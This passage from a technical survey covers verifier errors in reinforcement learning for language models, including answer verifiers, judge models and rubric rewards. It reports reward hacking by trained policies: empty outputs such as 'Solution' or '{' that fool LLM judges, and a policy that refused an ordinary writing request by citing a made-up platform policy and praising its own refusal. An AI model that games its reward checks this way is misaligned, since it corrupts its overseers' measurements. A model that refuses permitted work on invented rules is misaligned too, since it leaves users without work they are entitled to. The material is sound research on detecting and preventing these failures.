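In theory, KL-penalized training shouldn't change the mix of correct and wrong outputs among those the check accepts. In DPO's derivation, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the same factor for all outputs that share a prompt and a reward. If the reference model writes three accepted correct outputs to a prompt for every accepted wrong one, so does the optimal policy. In practice, the mix can shift because gradient steps change parameters that affect all outputs, often with little or no KL penalty.

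*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this shift by dividing outputs into correct, hacked (accepted but wrong) and rejected. Let p be the probability that the check accepts an output, which is also the expected reward, and let q be the hacked share of accepted outputs. The probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.48. If q rises to 0.6 instead, it falls to 0.32, even though the expected reward rises by the same amount.

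Now let c, h and n be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct, hacked and rejected groups. Each is the direction in parameter space that makes its group more probable fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

(h − c) · (c − n) + q × |h − c|² > 0

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive if a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacked outputs over correct ones. The other term is never negative and increases with q if the gradients stay the same, so the hacked share can grow faster as it gets larger.

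For a policy with one output of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the first term is −1 and |h − c|² is 2. The hacked share then grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted outputs. Shared parameters can lower that threshold. When a simulation started with a hacked share of 30%, that share grew throughout, while correctness rose and then fell. When the share started at 10%, correctness and reward both improved.

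The derivation assumes that the verifier never changes, that it accepts every correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps (gradient flow). Moya and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds, the check accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made hacking easy by including the hint and by first fine-tuning the model on examples, 30% of which were hacks, so the result confirms that the mechanism works in a language model but doesn't indicate how common it is.

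Li and colleagues offer a reason why some false acceptances spread and others fade. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, a setup small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. The check always accepted one wrong answer per problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, wrong answers held 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted mistake, because training on the other 63 problems penalized that answer and the penalty carried over through the shared parameters. When the check accepted the same mistake on all 64 problems, the share rose to an average of 16.0%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Accuracy was 97.4% with different mistakes and 84.0% with the shared one.

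This might explain why the results on leaky tests differ from those on the train puzzles. A gap in one task's tests usually lets through errors specific to that task, whereas listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues propose their account only as a hypothesis about larger models, and in their experiments the size of the training steps also affected whether hacking rose or fell.

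### What the training record can't reveal

Engineers watching a run see the prompts, rollouts, rewards and gradients. Moya and colleagues prove that engineers can't tell from this record alone whether the verifier is accepting wrong outputs. Two worlds can have the same policy and verifier, even though every accepted output is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same rollouts and gradients with the same probabilities. An alarm based on the record would go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate would equal its false-alarm rate.

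Knowing that some accepted outputs are hacks doesn't help identify them. Any accepted output could be either correct or a hack without changing the record, so a method that uses only the record must be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. No adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct outputs, because the two groups could be swapped and the record would stay the same. The KL penalty therefore can't guarantee this either.

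These proofs cover every possible definition of correctness that is consistent with the verifier's verdicts. In practice, people also have knowledge of the task that isn't built into the verifier. An engineer who reads a list of train names instead of a rule can use that knowledge to see the problem immediately.

### Audits

An audit adds that knowledge by testing whether a sample of the check's verdicts is right. For false rejections, even a rough estimate of the error rate is useful. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use appeals, in which a small verifier model re-examines about 10% of the outputs that a rule rejected. Their training method adjusts the gradient for the estimated rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the rejections were artificial and depended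 on format. With real verifiers, the gain over the plain rule was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction also failed in a study where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied.

To correct for false acceptances, the policy has to learn which accepted outputs are wrong, and an average error rate doesn't identify them. Moya and colleagues audit accepted outputs and adjust each update to make the hacks they find less probable. This adjustment can also suppress correct outputs that share parameters with the hacks, so they remove the part of it that points along the reward gradient. For small steps, the adjustment then leaves the growth of total acceptance unchanged, so any probability it takes from hacked outputs must go to correct ones.

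The guarantee holds only if audits cover every hack the policy writes and the correction outweighs the reward for those hacks. In the digit experiment, training still worked when the researchers audited only some of the accepted outputs. Accuracy reached 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them and 97.2% when they audited all of them.

In a run the size of R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts and half of them accepted, auditing even a quarter of the accepted ones would mean about 660,000 audits. That is a lot for people to check, so the auditor would have to be a slower and more accurate verifier. Egashira and colleagues tested an even simpler arrangement that replaces the faulty check with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing so every 10 steps largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required a perfect check every other step.

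Repairing the check takes less work if developers know which errors to fix first. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, two repairs that removed the same number of errors produced accuracies up to 38 points apart, and they recommend starting with mistakes the model makes on many prompts. For the leaky Python tests, Gupta and Joshi report that 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false acceptances. But a fixed sample can reveal only errors the policy already makes, and in Helff and colleagues' run the scores didn't separate until around step 250.

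## Models that check answers against a reference

Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, because a correct answer can be written in forms that their rules don't cover. An *answer verifier* is a language model that makes the comparison instead. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's output, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. The reward is 1 if they are and 0 if they are not.

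Judging whether an output is correct is much easier with a reference answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scalar reward models that don't take a reference answer as input on the mathematical part of VerifyBench, a set of outputs labeled correct or incorrect. The models' accuracy was between 47 and 53%, about the same as guessing, since half the outputs are correct. Such models learn to rank answers to the same prompt, so they are poorly suited to judging a single answer. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters that also received the reference answer reached 89.4%.

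### The same answer in different notation

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference answer is −4ni, with the imaginary unit i in upright type. A model answered −4in, with an italic i. Math-Verify, an open-source checking program from Hugging Face, parses answers into expressions that an algebra library can compare. It marked these two as different.

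Aggarwal and colleagues blame the reversed order and the two ways of writing i. The order alone shouldn't matter, because algebra software treats ni and in as equal. More likely, the parser read the upright and italic i as separate symbols, say i₁ and i₂. Subtracting one answer from the other then leaves 4n(i₂ − i₁), which doesn't simplify to zero. A language model's training data includes many examples of the imaginary unit written both ways, and Aggarwal and colleagues found that models handle cases like this well.

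An engineer could add a rule for upright letters, but other cases would need their own rules. In a second example, the reference answer begins with the words "The generating function is" and calls its index n, while the model's answer calls it m. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also warns that parsing the reference answer directly can change the expression.

Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, which a program comparing numbers cannot detect. If the question asks for an expression in its simplest form, however, an equal but unsimplified answer is wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this rule in *CompassVerifier*. They collected more than 30 such patterns by asking annotators to explain their verdicts. Another is that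 one of several listed solutions is enough, unless the question asks for all of them.

### How often each kind errs

Hong and colleagues compared Math-Verify with Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a verifier, on the same 1,098 outputs:

| Verifier | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 345 | 204 | 15 | 534 |
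| Qwen3-4B | 543 | 6 | 58 | 491 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. Math-Verify has a precision of 96% (345 of 360) and a recall of 63% (345 of 549). Qwen3-4B has a precision of 90% and a recall of 99%.

The program rejects 204 of the correct outputs (37%). If errors were independent at that rate, then in the earlier GRPO group of eight with two correct rollouts, the program would reject exactly one of the two 47% of the time, and training would discourage that correct answer. It would reject both 14% of the time, leaving no training signal. But the errors are probably not independent, because a parser that can't read a reference answer will reject every correct rollout for that problem. The policy then learns nothing from the problem, however often it solves it.

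The slope of the reward, the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, is 0.60 for Math-Verify and 0.88 for Qwen3-4B, so Qwen3-4B is clearly the better reward on this measure. However, it accepts 10.6% of wrong outputs, compared with 2.7% for Math-Verify, and this matters more on hard problems. If only a tenth of the outputs are correct and the error rates stay the same, 28% of the outputs that Math-Verify accepts are wrong, compared with 49% for Qwen3-4B.

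A recall of 63% is low even for a program. Huang and colleagues tested three such programs on outputs from four common training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, and found an average recall of 86%. Recall was 78% on the hardest set and below 60% on general science questions. It was also lower for stronger policies, because they reach complicated answers that weaker policies never do. A program that works well at the start of a project may therefore limit progress later.

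Aggarwal and colleagues compared Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 with human annotators on 168 pairs of answers, all chosen because the two programs had disagreed about them. Math-Verify agreed with the annotators on 6% of the pairs and o3 on 94%. Since one program had to be wrong on every pair, these figures don't measure how often Math-Verify errs overall. They do show that it sometimes accepts answers that aren't equivalent, as well as rejecting some that are. Of the 93 pairs in this set that Math-Verify had called equivalent, 88 were not.

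### Training with a program or a model

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on a set of difficult problems, using a different verifier for each run. CompassVerifier is their own family of fine-tuned answer verifiers. The scores are percentages, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Verifier used in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
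| Math-Verify | 63.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 81.2 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 82.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 83.3 | 21.2 | 17.2 |

Every model verifier in the study beat the program by a wide margin, while the differences between the models were small. The size of the margin is hard to trust, though, because Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same base model with Math-Verify on other problems and reached 23.0% on AIME 2024, more than any run in the table. The untrained model also scored much higher in their tests, at 12.5%, so the two teams must have tested it differently. As with the gains from random rewards, some of the improvement may be in how the model presents its answers, and the model may simply learn this faster with a verifier that tolerates untidy answers.

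Aggarwal and colleagues varied the problems as well as the verifier. DeepScaleR is a set of competition problems, mostly with numerical answers. The Principia Collection, which they built, has 248,748 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Its reference answers come from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which solved each problem eight times. They kept an answer if at least five of the eight attempts agreed. Three verifiers then supplied the rewards: Math-Verify, GPT-OSS-120B, and a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters called general-verifier. The table gives the average over eight test scores, which was 13.3 before training:

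| Training problems | Math-Verify | general-verifier | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Principia Collection | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

Replacing the program with a 120-billion-parameter model gained less than 2 points on answers that are easy to parse and 15.5 points on complex answers. The best overall result is only about 3 points above what the program achieved on DeepScaleR, so the main benefit of a strong answer verifier is that it makes problems with complex answers usable for training.

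General-verifier agreed with the human annotators on 83% of the 168 disputed pairs, yet training with it on the Principia Collection left the policy worse than before. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same verifier did no harm on DeepScaleR. A more likely explanation is that the policy rarely solved the Principia problems correctly, and so learned to produce outputs that general-verifier wrongly accepts. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test this, but other studies have found such outputs.

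### Program first, model on rejection

Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of verifier. Math-Verify checks every output, and a language model rechecks only the ones that Math-Verify rejects. This saves computation and avoids a weakness of small models, which can overthink a simple comparison and reject a plainly correct answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO. With the program alone checking answers, the policy's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0%. Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as a second checker raised the best average to 57.3% but increased training time by 25.7%. Training longer with the program alone did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the program accepted only 47% of correct answers, the policy trained with both checkers scored 3.6 points higher than the one trained with the program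 alone.

Huang and colleagues describe the hybrid as keeping the program's high precision, and its precision on ordinary outputs was over 98%. But it accepts any output that either verifier accepts, so its false acceptance rate can't be lower than the model's alone. If the errors in Hong and colleagues' table were independent, a hybrid of those two verifiers would accept 13% of wrong outputs. The program doesn't protect against an output designed to fool the model, because it rejects that output and passes it to the model.

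### More accurate and easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On outputs that the program had rejected, its precision rose from 68 to 73% and its recall from 49 to 62%. In reinforcement learning, however, the fine-tuned verifier did worse than the original. After about 450 steps the training reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's ratings of the same policy steadily fell. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish. Its best average before the collapse was 55.6%, hardly better than with the program alone.

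Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, saw a similar collapse with a verifier almost 50 times as large, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the verifier kept accepting. Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty outputs like these, including a blank space and a colon, on problems from five datasets. The table sets the results beside each verifier's accuracy on the full VerifyBench:

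| Verifier | Accuracy on ordinary outputs | Empty outputs accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

The larger Qwen model is more accurate than the smaller one but accepts five times as many empty outputs. The proprietary models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, but we could not tell from the accuracy column, because a benchmark measures accuracy on outputs that models wrote while trying to solve the problem, and hardly any of those consist of only a colon. In training, however, such outputs can bring high reward. The 72-billion-parameter model accepted the single word "Solution" on 91% of AIME problems,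 so a policy that can solve a fifth of them would get far more reward by writing that word than by trying to solve them.

Training can reinforce such an output only if the policy produces it. Before fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' small verifier accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, yet the policy they trained with it never exploited this weakness. They suggest that the policy was not strong enough to find it. If so, a verifier that was safe in one run may not be safe with a stronger policy.

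### What makes a verifier harder to fool

The easiest defence that Zhao and colleagues tested was to leave the question out of the verifier's prompt. This cut the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty outputs from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues recommend the change for mathematics but not for general reasoning, where a verifier often needs the question. Even in mathematics, a verifier without the question can't check whether the answer had to be in simplest form.

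This finding may explain an apparent contradiction. Huang and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-72B with 13 kinds of misleading output, which fooled it only 1.2% of the time on average. They added the question to the prompt for their fine-tuned verifiers, which suggests that the prompt for the general-purpose models did not include it. This difference also complicates their claim that fine-tuning made the small verifier more fragile, because the prompt changed along with the weights. After fine-tuning, the verifier's acceptance of misleading prefixes rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, though its acceptance of gibberish fell by half.

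Asking the verifier to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably reduce its acceptance of empty outputs. The acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Training on examples of the attack worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 labeled outputs from earlier work and added 20,000 of their own, each only the first sentence of a solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode", and labeled as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty outputs on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten had appeared in its training data. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%. Most of the improvement came from the older data, since fine-tuning on those 160,000 examples alone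 reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added sentences mainly helped in the worst case, where they reduced the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a verifier fragile. Huang and colleagues think the form of the output matters, because verifiers that write out their reasoning first give an attacker more text to influence than *discriminative* verifiers, which return a verdict directly. One discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the outputs in each of the six main kinds of attack. When they used it for training on DeepScaleR, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout, and the policy didn't collapse. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models also learned to predict a bare yes or no. But a direct verdict isn't enough without suitable training, since the unmodified 72-billion-parameter model accepted most empty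 outputs when it answered directly.

### Updating the verifier along with the policy

Hong and colleagues' own verifier, VerifyRM, is a further counterexample. This scalar reward model reads the question, the reference answer and the output, and returns a score between 0 and 1 without generating any text. They trained it on 58,700 outputs for which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict. When they used it as a fixed reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 and the policy's accuracy collapsed.

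Their method, Cooper, keeps training the verifier while the policy learns. Each step has two parts:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts per problem, VerifyRM scores them against the reference answer, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The software picks a rollout that Math-Verify accepts and has an assistant model rewrite it so that it ends in a wrong answer, repeating this until Math-Verify rejects the result. VerifyRM then trains on the pair with the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model.

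Cooper can use Math-Verify even though it misses many correct outputs, because the outputs it accepts are usually correct and Cooper needs only one per problem. VerifyRM scores all the rollouts, including those that Math-Verify can't parse.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2 | 24.8 |
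| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

These are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the averages printed for the Qwen model don't match them. (*Cooper* gives 38.9 for the fixed verifier, which understates the collapse.) Updating the verifier prevented the collapse on both models, and VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed close to 89.7% throughout. The gain over the plain program was about half a point, small enough that another training run could reverse it. Cooper also has to run and train a second model.

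Cooper's defence also has a gap. Its incorrect examples are complete solutions with a wrong ending, which do not resemble a lone "{" or the word "Solution". If the policy switched entirely to outputs like these, Math-Verify would accept none of them. The software would then have no correct rollout to build a pair from, so it would skip the verifier's update when one was needed.

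## Judge models and rubrics for tasks without a reference answer

An answer verifier can't score a reply to the nervous speaker, because there is no reference answer to compare it with. The reward has to come from a scalar reward model or from a judge model, which writes an assessment before it gives a score.

Judge models are slower than scalar reward models because they may generate hundreds of tokens to write an assessment, while a scalar reward model needs one pass. But developers can change a judge's criteria by editing its prompt, without collecting new comparisons. They can also sample several assessments of the same answer and combine them, which would not help with a scalar reward model because its score is fixed. And because an assessment is generated text, developers can train a judge with reinforcement learning in the same way as a policy.

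### DeepSeek-GRM

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge model trained from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Given a prompt and one or more answers, the model writes criteria suited to that prompt, called *principles*. It then writes a critique of the answers based on these principles and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

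An early experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On hard chat comparisons, untrained Gemma picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with its own principles, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had already led to correct scores. Selecting the GPT-4o principles required knowing the right answers, so the 68.0% result shows only what is possible with good principles.

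Training had two stages. The researchers first sampled the model's assessments of answers with known preference labels, discarded those that picked the wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For some samples they told the model in advance which answer was best, and its critiques in those samples were sometimes less thorough. The second stage used GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise. A program can compute this reward, so the judge itself was trained through RLVR, with preference labels in place of reference answers.

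To combine several assessments, the software adds up their scores. If one assessment gives two answers 7 points each, they tie. Two more assessments might give 8 and 6 points to the first answer and 6 and 6 to the second, for totals of 21 and 19. A *meta reward model*, which is a scalar reward model trained to predict whether an assessment is correct, can also discard the worse half of the assessments before the vote. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of reward-model tests:

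| Assessments per comparison | Ordinary judge, same base model | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-GRM with meta reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Taking 32 votes raised the score by three points, but about two of those only recovered what random sampling had lost, since a single assessment with sampling turned off scored 69.9. The meta reward model adds almost another two points, so a good part of the final accuracy comes from a scalar model.

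A scalar reward model trained from the same base on compatible data averaged 68.6. It scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM's unsampled assessments on pairs where correctness is checkable (66.7 to 59.8) but much lower on RMB, another of the four test sets (57.9 to 69.0). Liu, Wang and colleagues left training a policy against the judge for future work, so these figures measure only how well the judge ranks fixed answers.

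### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

DeepSeek-GRM's reward depends only on the final scores, so training never checks whether the critique is true. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured what this does to a judge. Their judge compares two answers by writing a list of criteria, choosing a winner or a tie for each one, and then naming an overall winner. They tested it on comparisons for which people had written detailed feedback:

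| Training | Overall verdict correct | Verdicts on single criteria correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| GRPO, rewarding only the overall verdict | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| GRPO, also supervising the criteria | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the overall verdict made the judge's verdicts more accurate but its reasons less accurate. The judge can pick a winner from superficial cues such as length, then fill in the criteria to match. For the version in the last row, the judge was rewarded for agreeing with a second model that assessed each criterion separately, without seeing the judge's overall choice. The judge also received guidance from good reference rubrics during training. Another language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, matched the judge's criteria with the human feedback, so the last column contains some error. Even so, an engineer who reads a judge's explanation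 to learn why an answer scored highly may be reading a justification written to fit the score.

### A rubric as the reward

Developers can also fix the criteria before training starts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria with weights. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all of them:

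r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, phrased as mistakes the answer avoids, got 0.9. An invented four-item rubric for the nervous speaker shows how the sum works. The third answer offers sympathy and no advice:

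| Criterion | Weight | Warm answer | Blunt answer | Sympathy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a practical step to take today | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Acknowledges the stress | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Suggests points for the audience to remember | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| Avoids brushing the worry aside | 0.9 | yes | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.9/2.9 = 1.00 | 1.0/2.9 = 0.34 | 1.6/2.9 = 0.55 |

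The sympathetic answer scores higher than the blunt one even though it fails the only essential criterion. A weighted sum lets other criteria make up for failing an essential one unless the essential weights are very large.

Gunjal and colleagues got the best results when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10, which also avoids choosing numerical weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations scored with rubrics written by physicians, the model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained with the same judge and no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than one fixed list of general criteria.

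That baseline had a disadvantage, because the models that wrote the rubrics had seen reference answers and the judge in the baseline had not. When the judge also saw the reference answer, the rubric's advantage was small. A further experiment on 3,500 HealthBench prompts separates the two effects (scores on held-out conversations, in percent):

| | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
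|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Judge with a model-written rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

A rubric added 8.1 points when no reference answer was available and 4.2 points when one was. Human-written rubrics reached 34.8, about the same as model-written rubrics based on references. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes even its weakest rubric version as significantly better than a judge with a reference answer, but its table shows a difference of 0.3 points. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it favours policies trained on them, but this problem doesn't affect the gain on GPQA-Diamond.

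### Checklists for labeling pairs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to label pairs for DPO. For each requirement in an instruction, a judge model gives 25 sampled scores between 0 and 100, and a specialized program also checks the requirement where that is possible. The combined score decides which of two responses counts as preferred. The baselines included the same judge without a checklist, a judge that rated four general qualities, and two ready-made reward models, Skywork's and ArmoRM. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list results for these methods with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two benchmarks of general chat:

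| Source of the DPO labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Judge rating four general qualities | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Checklist | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| ArmoRM | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |

Using the checklist was clearly better than using the same judge without one, but it did not beat the Skywork reward model on these benchmarks, despite the paper's title. Checklists target an instruction's specific requirements, while general chat benchmarks also measure many other things.

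### Dividing a rubric between a model and code

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, extend checking by programs to individual rubric items. They work with questions about images, where a program can often check the final answer but not the description or reasoning that led to it. About 61% of the criteria in their training data for the judge were checkable by code.

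Suppose a question asks what time a clock in a photo shows, and the right answer is 3:40. Scoring this criterion takes two steps:

1. A language model reads the response and extracts the time it gives.
2. A program compares the extracted time with 3:40.

The model in the first step sees neither the photo nor the target time. Otherwise it might copy 3:40 from the target or read the clock itself, and credit the response with an answer it never gave. For criteria that code can't decide, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference text, the same model acts as a judge and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. Yu and colleagues also forbid turning a judgement into a value. If the model extracted "true" for "the man wears a red hat" and the program compared that with "true", the program would only confirm the model's opinion.

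A gate prevents strong results on minor criteria from making up for failures on essential ones. If an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them, its reward is zero. In the nervous speaker example, this would reduce the sympathetic answer from 0.55 to 0 and leave the blunt one at 0.34.

They also spread out scores that are too close together. If the responses in a group copy a text with accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and all three pass, the scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With a single criterion, GRPO would do much the same when it divides by the standard deviation. The spreading matters when the software adds up scores from several criteria, because a criterion with nearly identical scores would otherwise hardly affect the total.

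Yu and colleagues first trained the judge on labels from several frontier models. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy on single criteria from 71.7% to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%. They then used the judge to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, on three datasets. Its average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for RLVR on the same data. For both methods, the reported scores come from the best checkpoint, chosen on those same benchmarks.

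An audit tested how often the judge gave undeserved credit to 1,000 specially written bad responses:

| Kind of response | Model and code | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to deceive the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The two arrangements were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, at 95.0% and 95.3%, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the benefit of code. That benefit is modest. On deceptive responses, the judge gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria that code checks, compared with 13.7% of those that the model judges alone. Code compares the values exactly, but a learned model extracts one of them, and a deceptive response can make the model extract an answer that isn't there.

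### What a policy learns from a reasoning judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons at length is harder to exploit. They adapted the design that Gao and colleagues had used for scalar reward models. The gold judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores. Some predicted the score directly, which makes them similar to scalar reward models. Others learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning before giving a score, and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers then trained three policies against these judges and had the gold judge score the results.

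Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking its reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their score from the gold judge fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Adding rubrics written by the gold judge raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), but the policies still hacked it.

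Training with reasoning judges succeeded by the study's own measure, the gold score, which kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. One of these judges had only 4 billion parameters and a lower agreement (85.9) than the larger non-reasoning judge.

Reading the outputs showed otherwise. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model trained from Llama 3.1 8B refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, praised its refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected over 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, without success.

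The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy just above DeepSeek-R1. A version trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Policies trained from Qwen models did not score as high.

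Two further tests suggest why the gold score rose. When the researchers trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate, the policies went back to ordinary hacking and the gold score fell. Shorter reasoning also gave worse results: judges that wrote about 43 tokens led to more hacking than those that wrote 200, and neither did as well as judges that wrote nearly 1,000. A judge that closely imitates the gold judge probably also picks up its weaknesses, so an output that wrongly gets a high score from the imitator gets one from the gold judge too. The hacking was discovered only because people read the outputs, since the gold score did not fall as it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

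### Longer answers that cover more criteria

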